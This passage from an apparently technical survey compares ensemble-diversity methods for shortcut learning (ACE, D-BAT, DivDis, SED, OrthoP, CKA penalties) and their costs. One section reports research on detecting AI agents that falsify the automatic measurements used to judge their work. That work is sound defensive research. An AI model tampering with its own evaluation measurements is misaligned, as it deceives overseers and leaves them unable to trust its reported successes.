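The gains are clear on corrupted photographs and very small on new kinds of object, and they came with a loss of accuracy. The SED ensemble that best detected corruption classified only 1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, because its five models predicted five different classes for practically every image. The ensemble used for new objects was 82.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary ensemble. A user who wants both good predictions and the best detection of corruption would need two separate ensembles.

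Instead of a disagreement dataset, SED uses the training labels and the assumption that hard examples are the ones that break a shortcut. But an example can also be hard because its label is wrong or ambiguous. One of the ImageNet-R pictures on which the SED models disagreed most was a cowboy hat drawn in the style of a comic book, and "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class.

### Disagreeing on only part of the data

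If unlabelled data from the new setting are available, the remaining difficulty is that two good models should agree on some inputs. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have the user set the minimum share of inputs on which the models should disagree. They call the true share the mix rate. With two features and two classes, the mix rate is one minus the spurious ratio, so it is 0.5 for balanced data and 1 for reversed data.

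ACE trains two heads on a shared body. Both learn the training labels in the usual way. On each batch of unlabelled inputs, the method then takes four steps:

1. For every input, it computes the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, which is p₁(0) · p₂(1). It does the same for the opposite pattern, p₁(1) · p₂(0).
2. For each pattern, it selects the k inputs with the highest probability. With 64 inputs and an assumed share of 0.5, k is 16.
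3. It treats the pattern as the correct answer for the selected inputs and trains both heads towards it.
4. It ignores the inputs that it did not select.

The loss on the unlabelled data is therefore

(1/k) Σ [−log p₁(0) − log p₂(1)] + (1/k) Σ [−log p₁(1) − log p₂(0)]

where the first sum covers the inputs selected for the pattern (0,1) and the second covers those selected for (1,0). This is a form of self-training, in which a model's own predictions become its training targets. The heads start with small differences due to their random starting weights, and the loss enlarges the differences where they are already greatest. Since early predictions are unreliable, Daniels and colleagues raise the assumed share gradually from zero.

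The targets are always definite, so a head cannot achieve a low loss by giving every unlabelled input a probability of 50%, as it can with DivDis. These targets also push the boundary between the classes away from regions where many inputs lie. Daniels and colleagues expect this to favour features that people would recognise, because they assume such features divide the data into well-separated clusters.

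In the two-bit example, requiring both patterns rules out every pair of the four rules except the heads "answer c" and "answer s". These give 0 and 1 on the input (0,1), and 1 and 0 on the input (1,0). The two mixed rules also disagree on both inputs, but the stricter rule answers 0 each time and the looser one answers 1. With balanced data and an assumed share of at most 0.5, only "answer c" and "answer s" bring the loss to zero.

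This advantage depends on dividing the disagreements evenly between the patterns. In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, one pattern is much more common than the other. For these datasets, Daniels and colleagues select the most probable disagreements regardless of pattern, and the two mixed rules can then also reach zero loss. In their tests, the choice between the two versions has a large effect, so the user needs some idea of both the patterns' total share and the balance between them.

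Daniels and colleagues prove that the intended pair of heads has the lowest possible loss whenever the assumed share of each pattern is no higher than its true share. For D-BAT this holds only at a mix rate of 1, and for DivDis only when the two features are independent. Training may still find a different pair, because other pairs may have the same loss. For example, a head that tells the two datasets apart, as in D-BAT's failure case, also gives zero loss. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their heads can disagree because of unrelated features.

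### Choosing settings without labels

Without labels from the new setting, D-BAT and DivDis leave open how to set the penalty strength or when to stop training. Accuracy on held-out training data is a poor basis for these choices under complete correlation. Daniels and colleagues instead use the equally weighted sum of the two parts of ACE's loss, computed on held-out training data and held-out unlabelled data. Across five datasets, this sum was almost perfectly correlated with test error. For DivDis and D-BAT, the same kind of sum predicted test error well only when the mix rate suited the method.

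A similar calculation can help set the assumed share. If 50% of the inputs are disputed and the user assumes 30%, ACE can fill its selection with genuine disagreements and reach a low loss. If the user assumes 70%, it must also select inputs on which c and s agree, and the loss rises. Daniels and colleagues therefore train ACE with a range of shares and choose the highest share before the loss clearly rises. This signal was very strong on the artificial images and moderate on photographs. However, they used knowledge of the true mix rates and the test results to decide how large an increase counts as clear.

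The label-free procedure chooses only the training settings. In the main tests, Daniels and colleagues used test labels to decide which head represented which feature, so a user would still need a few labels or another way to choose a head.

### ACE compared with DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in which the two features were completely correlated in the training data. The tasks used points in a plane, digits joined to clothing, digits joined to vehicles, Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of MultiNLI. The researchers varied the mix rate of the unlabelled data from 0.1 to 1 and measured how accurately the two heads recovered both features, compared with ordinary training.

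With an assumed share of 0.1, ACE was the best method at a true mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With an assumed share of 0.5, it was the best method at true rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a true rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, consistent with the tests by Benoit and colleagues. So ACE also depends on the mix of features, but unlike the other two losses, it lets the user adjust it to the data.

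D-BAT had a low median score at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to tasks where neither feature is much simpler than the other, so the first model mixes the two. Their set-up may also have contributed, because each D-BAT model trained for half as long as the ACE and DivDis heads, on batches half the size.

They also tested the methods on the standard version of Waterbirds, whose training set contains exceptions. The table shows average accuracy for the better head on each feature, and worst-group accuracy for birds, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

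| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, assumed share 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, assumed share 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with the larger share recovered the background far better than DivDis, which suggests that its two heads separated the features more cleanly. On the worst group of birds, the two methods differ by about three points, less than the variation between DivDis runs. Every method in the table scored below the 74.9% that ordinary training reached on the worst group in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues. The results therefore support ACE over its rivals under the same conditions, but not over well-tuned ordinary training.

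When the second head learned from background labels instead of bird labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. This supports the explanation that D-BAT needs a first model that relies on only one feature. For ACE with a share of 0.5, the background labels raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models, in a task where an AI agent's work is judged by automatic measurements that the agent can falsify. The model has to tell real successes from fake ones. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted training data, but about 10% of cases in the untrusted data are fake positives, in which the measurements look good despite a bad outcome.

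The task provides unusually precise prior knowledge. Tampering happens only when the outcome is bad, so the two heads can disagree in only one pattern, and Daniels and colleagues trained ACE on that pattern alone. This knowledge also shows which head to use without labels, because the head that tracks real outcomes must predict "bad" wherever the two disagree.

The experiments used two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. The strongest existing method, which looks for cases where several measurements contradict one another, scored an AUC of 0.985 on the first benchmark and 0.961 on the second. ACE scored within 0.01 of that method on the first. On the second, it scored lower than that method but well above DivDis and the simple baselines. Unlike the strongest method, ACE did not use the measurements from the untrusted data, so it could still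 work if an agent left no contradictory measurements.

### A disagreement loss for more than two classes

All the ACE experiments had two classes. With more than two, a model can lower its disagreement loss and still give the same answer as the other model, as Rosenfeld and Garg pointed out about D-BAT's loss. The flaw that Marchant and colleagues found in Rosenfeld and Garg's own loss has the same effect on inputs common in both the training data and the disagreement data. That flaw also affects the loss in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which trains disagreeing models to detect harmful changes in data.

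Suppose there are ten classes, and the first model correctly labels an input "cow". The cross-entropy pushes the second model towards "cow", while the disagreement loss pushes it away. Let ρ be the weight of the disagreement loss on this input divided by the weight of the cross-entropy. This ratio depends on the penalty strength and on how common the input is in each dataset. If ρ is above 1, the second model minimizes the combined loss by disagreeing with the first.

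The 2022 loss trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all the classes except "cow". At ρ = 2, the combined loss is lowest when "cow" has a probability of 1/3 and the nine other classes have about 7% each. The model therefore still predicts "cow", although disagreement is weighted twice as heavily as agreement. With ten classes, this error occurs whenever ρ is between 1 and 9. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is narrower, from 1 to 1.8. With two classes, the error doesn't occur under either loss.

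Marchant and colleagues replace these losses with

−log(1 − p)

where p is the second model's probability for the class to avoid. The formula says nothing about how to divide the remaining probability. At ρ = 2, "cow" again gets 1/3, but the model can now put the other 2/3 on a single class and so disagree.

They present a proof that this loss, together with cross-entropy, is consistent for any number of classes, meaning that minimising it perfectly also maximises true disagreement. One step of the argument seems incomplete, however, because the loss allows the model to disagree but does not require it to. Spreading the remaining 2/3 evenly over nine classes gives the same loss as putting it all on one, but the model then still predicts "cow". D-BAT's loss reduces to the same formula when the first model is certain of its answer, so Rosenfeld and Garg's criticism applies here too.

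In practice, the new loss produced more disagreement. Marchant and colleagues compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of dataset shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger difference in disagreement in almost 80% of them. They also used it to detect harmful changes in heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With ten patients from the new source, the AUC was 0.908, compared with 0.821 for the 2022 loss. With twenty patients, it was 0.984, compared with 0.913.

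All three losses are equivalent on two-class tasks such as Waterbirds or the digit-and-vehicle images, so the correction makes no difference there. The user also still has to supply well-chosen unlabelled inputs and decide how strongly the models should disagree on them.

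## Separating models by directions, weights and representations, 2022–2026

Some methods use only the training set and need no disagreement data. They block a later model from using whatever an earlier one relied on, without requiring it to make different predictions. The clearest success is in Yunis (2026), *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. After many rounds of blocking, small networks followed the photograph instead of the digit on roughly 70% of images where the two conflicted. On larger image networks, the same technique did no better than an ordinary ensemble. Penalizing similar representations gained about six percentage points on those larger networks, but nothing Yunis tried gave a clear gain on language models.

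### Dividing one classifier out of another

Xu and colleagues, in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, start with two classifiers. The principal classifier w₁ uses only one known feature, and the full classifier w uses everything in the input. They then compute a third classifier that uses only what remains. If P(y) is the share of label y in the data, its probability for that label is proportional to

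P(y) · w(y) / w₁(y)

Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and a picture shows a camel on grass. The grass alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "cow", and the animal's shape gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "camel". A full classifier that uses both features multiplies the odds and gets 9 × ¼ = 2.25 in favour of "cow". Dividing by 9, the odds from the principal classifier, which uses only the grass, leaves ¼, so the new classifier gives "camel" a probability of 80%. This method needs no further training, and unlike a penalty on input gradients, it doesn't depend on how the two features are mixed in the pixels.

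The multiplication is valid only if the two features vary independently among examples with the same label. The method also requires that every input could, in principle, come from any class. Complete correlation violates this requirement. In the two-bit example, both classifiers should give the correct label a probability of 1, so the formula becomes 0/0 for the other label. Real networks give probabilities slightly below 1, but if both give 0.999, the ratios cancel and the new classifier gives each label a probability of 50%.

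Simplicity bias also causes the same failure. If the full classifier has learned only s, it equals the principal classifier, and dividing one by the other leaves no predictive information. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the full classifier with the gradient penalties of Ross and colleagues or Teney and colleagues. The division can't replace those methods because it can only isolate a feature that the full classifier already uses.

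Their experiments had enough exceptions to avoid the problem. In one, an image generator had to change the colour of a digit but keep the colour of the background, although the two usually changed together. An ordinary generator kept the background colour in 14.3% of images. A generator trained with the divided classifier in its loss kept it in every image, provided that the principal classifier had learned from images in which only the digit's colour differed. In another test, the principal classifier predicted labels in a census dataset from gender alone. Dividing it out lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 81.6% and reduced a measure of unequal error rates between the sexes from 0.20 to 0.12. A rival method designed for fairness did better on both measures.

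### Projecting a direction out of the input

A more direct way to withhold a feature is to delete it from the input before the next model trains. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) suggests that deleting a few directions could be enough. It defines a form of simplicity bias in which a network depends on only a few directions in the input, even though a second network could classify accurately from the rest. One test is to keep an input's components along those few directions and replace the rest with another input's. If the network has this bias, its output should barely change.

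They prove that this happens for data in which a straight boundary on one coordinate, x₁, separates the classes, while the other coordinates need a curved or broken boundary. The coordinates must vary independently within each class. Under these and some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up, if its training converges, computing a multiple of

max(0, γx₁ + 1) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

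where γ is the distance from zero to the nearest value of x₁ in either class. No other coordinate appears in the formula, however many of them predict the label perfectly. Morwani and colleagues also found that networks trained on Waterbirds and on a small subset of ImageNet depended on few directions.

Their remedy, OrthoP, trains networks in turn and projects out of the input the main directions that earlier networks used. If u is such a direction, with length 1, the next network receives

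x − (u · x)u

In the two-bit example, if the first model uses only s, then u = (0, 1), and the projection turns (c, s) into (c, 0). The two training inputs become (0,0) and (1,0), so the second model can fit the labels only by using c.

The case is less tidy when the first model uses both features but relies more on s than on c. With u = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the first model responds to 0.6c + 0.8s, and the projection leaves only the perpendicular combination, 0.8c − 0.6s. The table gives the values of both combinations, with each model's cut-off halfway between its two training inputs.

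| Input (c, s) | First model: 0.6c + 0.8s | Label (cut-off 0.7) | Second model: 0.8c − 0.6s | Label (cut-off 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1), in training | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first model predicts s and the second predicts c, so the projection still works. But the gap between the two training inputs has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.2, and a little noise in the bits would hide it. If the first model weights both bits equally, the gap disappears. The projection then leaves only a multiple of c − s, which is zero for both training inputs, so the second model has no signal to learn from. As with D-BAT, the method works only if the first model gives one feature more weight.

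### What a projection leaves behind

A linear projection removes the simple feature completely only if all information about it lies along the deleted directions. A handwritten digit covers many pixels, so if one network relies on a few of them, the next can still use the others. Teney and colleagues' successive models relied on different pixels in this way.

Traces can also be nonlinear. Suppose the input contains a third number t, which is 0 when s is 0 and is +1 or −1 equally often when s is 1. This could be an outline that is sometimes lighter and sometimes darker than its background. The average of t is zero in both classes, so a straight boundary on t cannot separate the classes, and projecting out s does not change t. But t² equals s, so a second network with a hidden layer can learn to ignore the sign of t and will keep following the simple feature.

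It is impossible to tell from the training data whether t is such a trace or a new feature. The complex coordinates in the theorem by Morwani and colleagues can look exactly like t, with the value 0 in one class and ±1 in the other. The distinction depends on whether t still follows the label when s does not, but under complete correlation s always follows the label in training.

Morwani and colleagues report that ensembles of the successive networks were much more robust to random noise in the input. This is good evidence that the networks used different directions, but weaker evidence that any of them had learned a complex feature, because noise affects all features and doesn't break the link between a particular shortcut and the label.

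### Collecting features from several rounds

OrthoP produces several separate networks. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, instead search for features in successive rounds of training and then combine them in one network. If that network represents both c and s, a user could choose between them by retraining only its last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with ordinary networks.

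According to Yunis, the drawback is that the search gives extra weight to examples that earlier networks got wrong. Like JTT and SED, it therefore depends on exceptions to the shortcut and has nothing to reweight when the correlation is complete. Even when there are exceptions, the next network must keep fitting the other examples too, because a network trained only on the errors could do as well by reversing s as by answering c.

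### Blocking directions in every layer

Yunis wanted a method that would work under complete correlation and would not rely on unlabelled data, and so extended the idea of projection from the input to the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The singular value decomposition splits this multiplication into separate channels:

Wx = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · x) uᵢ

Channel i measures how much of the input lies along the direction vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. In networks for images, speech and text, Yunis found that a few singular values grew much faster than the rest during training. Deleting the weaker half of the channels in nearly every layer hardly changed performance. The strongest channels were therefore a reasonable place to look for the features a network relies on.

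The method runs in rounds. After the first network has finished training, it takes the three strongest input directions of every layer except the last and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. Training then restarts from new weights, and every gradient step is projected:

∇W ← ∇W(I − VVᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The same projection applies to the weights, so the new layer does not respond to any input along a stored direction. Each round adds three directions per layer to V. With one stored direction in the first layer, the projection is the same as in the two-bit example.

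Yunis tested the method on the digit-and-photograph images of Shah and colleagues, using a four-layer network without convolutions and up to 50 rounds. To see which half of the image the network used, Yunis replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class and kept the label fixed. In the early rounds, swapping the digit produced almost 100% error, and swapping the photograph changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photograph produced more than 70% error and the error from swapping the digit fell below 50%, so the later networks usually followed the photograph when the two halves conflicted.

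The networks took many rounds to switch from the digit to the photograph. Pictures of the first layer show that the strongest channels in round one detected whole digits. In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer curves within the digits, and they relied on the photograph only once most of the information in the simpler digit half was inaccessible. Blocking strong channels did eventually make the networks use the photograph, whereas Teney and colleagues' successive models never stopped relying on the digit. By round 50 the method may have blocked 150 of the 256 directions that enter each hidden layer. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images fell as the rounds went on. Yunis attributes this to the photographs being harder, though the loss of capacity may have contributed.

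The result is roughly in line with those of D-BAT and DivDis on similar images, though the comparison is loose because those methods used different networks and a different test. They also needed unlabelled images with new pairings, which this method did not. A user would still have to choose the right round, and choosing by held-out accuracy would favour the first round.

In a second check, Yunis combined the middle-layer representations of five networks and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. Its accuracy was 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late rounds. This result is less clear than the first because the late-round accuracy varied by 3.9 points between runs.

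Two variations failed completely. In one, Yunis flattened each layer's weights into one long list of numbers and made the new gradients perpendicular to the old directions in that larger space. The networks never learned the photograph, probably because two long lists can easily be perpendicular by chance. The other used Muon, an optimiser that gives relatively more weight to a layer's weaker channels, and the networks still relied on the digit.

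### Perpendicular weights, same features

For a larger test, Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small versions of ImageNet photographs from ten of the 1,000 classes. To measure how much useful information the networks had extracted from these photographs, Yunis used a linear classifier on top of the finished networks to sort images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The table gives accuracy for ensembles of ten networks and for a single network four times as wide.

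| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One wide network | 25.1 ± 0.6 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 29.8 ± 0.4 |
| Ensemble with blocked directions | 30.4 ± 0.3 |
| Ensemble with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7 ± 0.3 |

Blocking directions added only 0.6 points to an ordinary ensemble. The networks' representations were also about as similar to one another as those of networks that differed only in random seed.

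Yunis explains this by noting that perpendicular directions can carry the same information. For example, a direction with two entries of 1 and a hundred of 0.1 is perpendicular to one with two entries of 1 and a hundred of −0.2, because their dot product is 2 − 100 × 0.02 = 0. The method therefore treats the second direction as new, but both respond in the same way to an image that mainly activates the first two entries. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in the order of their neurons. Yunis criticizes OrthoP similarly, because a network can easily get around its projection when the input has many dimensions.

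### Penalising similar representations

Reordering neurons does not affect the next measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), because it compares examples instead of weights. For each network, it takes the representations of a batch of images at some layer, subtracts their average, and computes the dot product for every pair of images. If K and L are the resulting tables for two networks, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√ΣKᵢⱼ² · √ΣLᵢⱼ²)

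The value is 1 if both networks treat the same pairs of images as similar to the same relative degree, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common. The formula printed in the thesis has the numerator's matrices the wrong way round for data with one row per image, so its value would change if the neurons were reordered. The version above follows the thesis's verbal description.

Yunis trained the first network normally. For each later network, Yunis added a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to a multiple of the network's average CKA with an earlier network, picked at random for each batch. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 29.8% to 35.7%, far more than the variation between runs. Searching over layers and penalty strengths gave the penalty an advantage, but a gain of six points is too large to be due to luck in that search.

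It is less clear what the gain means for simplicity bias. If each network's representation is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two numbers. Under complete correlation, c and s are identical on every training example, so a network that uses c and one that uses s have a CKA of 1, as do two networks that both use s. The penalty therefore does not favour switching from s to c. It can favour using other details that vary within a class. Among images that pair a zero with a car, for example, the slant of the zero and the colour of the car vary separately, so a network that represents one has a low CKA with a network that represents the other. Yunis reports the penalty only on data without a known shortcut, so whether this would lead a network to base its answer on the car remains an open question. The linear classifier also had access to all ten networks and to new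 labels, so the test measured the set's combined information and not the quality of any single member.

### Language models

Yunis then trained ensembles of six small language models on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. The score is the average cross-entropy loss when predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. The diversity methods fall into three groups.

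The first group used CKA. When the basic version failed, Yunis tried penalising only the most similar pair of layers, averaging the representations over each text, comparing individual tokens instead of whole texts, and compressing the representations with random projections. The second group trained models one after another with negative correlation learning, which rewarded a model for differing from the average of its own predictions and an earlier model's. This difference was measured over the probabilities of all tokens or only that of the correct one. The third group gave more weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly or with little confidence, and kept some weight on the rest.

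| Method | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| CKA, basic version | 7.69 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, most similar layers only | 7.71 ± 0.02 |
| CKA, averaged over each text | 7.72 ± 0.03 |
| CKA, individual tokens | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| CKA, random projections | 7.71 ± 0.05 |
| Negative correlation, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Negative correlation, squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
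| Negative correlation, correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| More weight on the worst errors only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on uncertain tokens | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| More weight on the most uncertain tokens only | 7.65 ± 0.02 |

The best methods improved on the ordinary ensemble by 0.03, about the size of the variation between runs. These are also the best results from a search over settings. Yunis tried replacing the plain average of the models' predictions with weights based on each model's uncertainty or its distance from the rest. These scored 7.69 and 7.67, compared with 7.68 for the plain average. The table above gives 7.65 for the plain average of the same runs, which also suggests that differences this small mean little.

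Yunis writes in the chapter's summary that the benefits of diversity extend to language modelling. The experiments support this only for ordinary ensembles, which reportedly did better on Wikipedia than a single model three times as wide.

The CKA penalty helped with images but not with text. To find out why, Yunis compared the models' gradients on the prediction task as well as their representations. In the image networks, the penalty made both less similar. In the language models, it made the representations less similar but left the gradients as similar as before, so the models had apparently satisfied the penalty without changing what they computed. The thesis attributes this to the difficulty of the task. Classifying images into ten classes leaves a network plenty of spare capacity to represent the same images in another way. Predicting text uses much more of that capacity, so it is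 easier to lower the penalty by rearranging the representations superficially.

The other two groups have different weaknesses. Negative correlation learning rewards disagreement even where the earlier model was right. Extra weight on hard tokens is wasted if they are unpredictable, as with an unfamiliar name. Yunis also suggests that the hard examples may already determine what an ordinary model learns, so emphasising them would produce the same solution. On this view, researchers still need a way to find subsets of the data from which models learn something different, without a person designing those subsets for each task.

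The test may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. With natural logarithms, a loss of 7.68 means that the ensemble typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200, so it was predicting Wikipedia very poorly. The data also contained no known shortcut, whereas the text tasks on which DivDis and ACE made gains had few classes, a known shortcut and unlabelled examples where the shortcut failed. Yunis's results are evidence against adding a general diversity penalty to language-model training to improve an ensemble. They don't show whether such a penalty could expose a specific shortcut in a language model.

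### Disagreeing variants of one trained network

All of these methods train a new network for every member of the set. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a trained network to explore its Rashomon set, the models that perform about as well but may predict differently on individual inputs.

Their method leaves the original weights alone and rescales the signals inside the network. At many points, it replaces a neuron's signal h with

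(1 + tanh a) · h + tanh b

The numbers a and b differ from neuron to neuron, but fixed random matrices compute all of them from one short list, z, which has between 2 and 64 entries. Setting z to zero gives back the original network. A search procedure called CMA-ES then proposes lists at random, scores the resulting networks, and concentrates on the region with the best scores. It needs no gradients. The score is

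D · exp(−Δ² / 2ε²)

where D measures how much the variant's predictions on the training set differ from the original's, Δ is the relative increase in training loss, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, a variant whose loss is 5% higher keeps 61% of its score, and one whose loss is 10% higher keeps 14%.

On CIFAR-10, the search produced 162 candidates in about two minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining. Retraining still gave more varied predictions on most measures. On CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays, the search found no acceptable variants when z had 16 or more entries.

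Under complete correlation, the score would make the ignored feature harder to find. If the original network outputs s, a variant that outputs c makes the same predictions on every training example, so D and the score are both zero. This is the lowest possible score, and a variant that makes a few arbitrary mistakes scores higher.

Eerlings and colleagues measured the diversity of the DIVERSE variants only through their outputs, which establishes that the variants predict differently but not that they rely on different features. They also switched off the rescaling in one layer at a time, which showed where in the network the disagreement arose but not which properties of the image caused it. They state that the variants may not differ in "interpretable or causally meaningful ways". *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports which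 features individual models use, but for another kind of network. Concept bottleneck models first predict named properties of an image and then derive the label from them, so one can list the ten properties that matter most to each model. Five equally good models recognised beavers from different combinations of physical, behavioural and contextual traits.

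## What the methods cost

Training a diverse set of models can take less compute than one ordinary training run or hundreds of times as much, depending mainly on how much of the network the models share. Tuning can take more compute than the training itself, and researchers usually tuned these methods with labelled images that a user may not have. Most methods lose little accuracy on data similar to the training data, but the loss grows with larger sets of models and stronger diversity penalties.

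### Training one body or many

Training small heads on a frozen extractor takes the least computation. Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments, including the sets of 96 models, on one laptop with a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti graphics card. All the heads process the same batch, so the extractor runs once per batch however many heads there are. Training already computes most of what the gradient penalty requires, but minimising the penalty adds work because it involves second derivatives. If a model is f = w²·s, for example, its gradient with respect to the input s is w², and minimising the penalty by gradient descent requires the derivative of w² with respect to the weight w. This takes little computation for a small head but much more for a full network. Teney and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train complete ResNets this way.

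DivDis trains the shared body as well as the heads. Each step processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch, so Lee and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step. Extra heads add very little. Each one has 34 weights in their collage network, compared with 3,394 for each additional model in Teney and colleagues' method.

The estimate of twice the computation assumes few classes. For every input, the published code builds a table with H²·C² entries, where H is the number of heads and C the number of classes. The table has 16 entries for two heads and two classes, but 25 million for five heads and 1,000 classes. At four bytes per entry, the larger tables would take 1.6 gigabytes for a batch of 16 inputs. Adding up the tables as they are built would avoid most of this memory use.

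Lee and colleagues suggest smaller batches to save time and memory, but these make the mutual information harder to estimate. In the two-bit example with balanced data, the heads "answer c" and "answer s" are independent. But in a random batch of two, the inputs differ in both bits a quarter of the time. The heads then look perfectly dependent, with a mutual information of 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.17 instead of zero. The error shrinks quickly as the batch grows, but with 1,000 classes there are a million pairs of labels whose probabilities must be estimated. *Agree to Disagree* raises this objection to DivDis and points out that D-BAT's loss is a sum over single inputs, so it works with batches of any size.

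D-BAT needs far more computation, because it trains complete networks in turn and compares each new one with all the earlier ones. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1 for two models, 10 for five and 1,225 for fifty. If a forward pass on a batch takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, an ordinary training step takes 3. A D-BAT step for model number m then takes 6 units for its two batches, plus 1 for each of the m − 1 earlier models, which must also make predictions on the unlabelled batch. The table gives the estimated total computation as a multiple of one ordinary training run, assuming equal batch sizes and equal numbers of steps.

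| Models | Pairs | Ordinary ensemble | DivDis | D-BAT | D-BAT with stored predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 12.3 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 2 | 507 | 99 |

The last column shows a possible reduction in computation. The earlier models no longer change, so a program could store their predictions on the disagreement data instead of computing them at every step. This works only if the images also stay fixed, which rules out random cropping. The method that blocks directions in every layer makes no pairwise comparisons, but its 50 rounds on the digit-and-photograph images still required 50 training runs.

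Pagliardini and colleagues could run most of their small experiments on free online hardware. For Camelyon17, Waterbirds and Office-Home, training the networks and tuning their settings took about two weeks on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. They trained only pairs of networks for most of these results, but trained each network for 60 to 600 passes through its data.

### Avoiding the pairwise comparisons

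The number of pairs matters less for some penalties than for others. The sum of all the dot products between the gradients v₁, v₂ and so on can be found without comparing any pair:

Σ vᵢ · vⱼ = ½ (‖Σ vᵢ‖² − Σ ‖vᵢ‖²), with the left-hand sum over all pairs

The dot products of all pairs of gradients can be summed by taking the squared length of the gradients' sum, subtracting each gradient's squared length, and halving the result. For the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three dot products are 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The gradients add up to (2, 2), whose squared length is 8, and their squared lengths add up to 4, so the shortcut also gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2. The computation needed for Teney and colleagues' penalty can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of models. The shortcut does not apply to D-BAT because its loss contains a logarithm for each pair.

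SED, which also uses D-BAT's loss, avoids most of the comparisons by picking one random pair of models per batch. Over many batches, it compares every pair. Rubinstein and colleagues timed one pass through ImageNet when they compared every pair among two or more randomly chosen models.

| Models in the set | Models compared per batch | Pairs per batch | Seconds per pass | Ensemble accuracy on ImageNet-A |
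|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 53 | 42.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 388 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 585 | 37.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2,189 | 50.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 4,213 | 49.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 7,244 | 48.5 |

For a set of five models, comparing one pair of models instead of all ten made training 11 times faster and improved accuracy. However, comparing all ten was better for detecting mildly corrupted photographs, with an AUC of 0.711 rather than 0.686. For fifty models, comparing all 1,225 pairs was too much for the available hardware.

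Rubinstein and colleagues measured that SED took 41 times as long to train fifty models as five, with one pair of models selected per batch. This contradicts their statement that the compute needed for training does not depend on the size of the set. The increase is possibly in part because each example's weight depends on the whole ensemble's loss, which requires a prediction from every model. If only the selected pair ran on each batch, the compute could stay constant, but each of the fifty models would then train on only 4% of the batches.

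These times also leave out some of the work. At 53 seconds per pass, the computer processed about 24,000 photographs a second, which is too fast for a large vision transformer on the graphics cards they used. They froze all but the last two layers, so they probably computed the frozen layers' outputs once and stored them.

### Accuracy on familiar data

On CIFAR-10, the D-BAT ensemble scored only 0.8 percentage points lower than an ordinary one. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, an ensemble of five SED models scored 85.3%, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary ensemble. With fifty models, the scores were 83.6% and 85.5%. The best single model in the larger SED ensemble scored only 82.6%, so the ensemble's score understates how much accuracy the individual models lost. Ensembles trained to disagree on DiffDiv's generated images lost far more, between 10 and 22 percentage points with one of the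 penalties.

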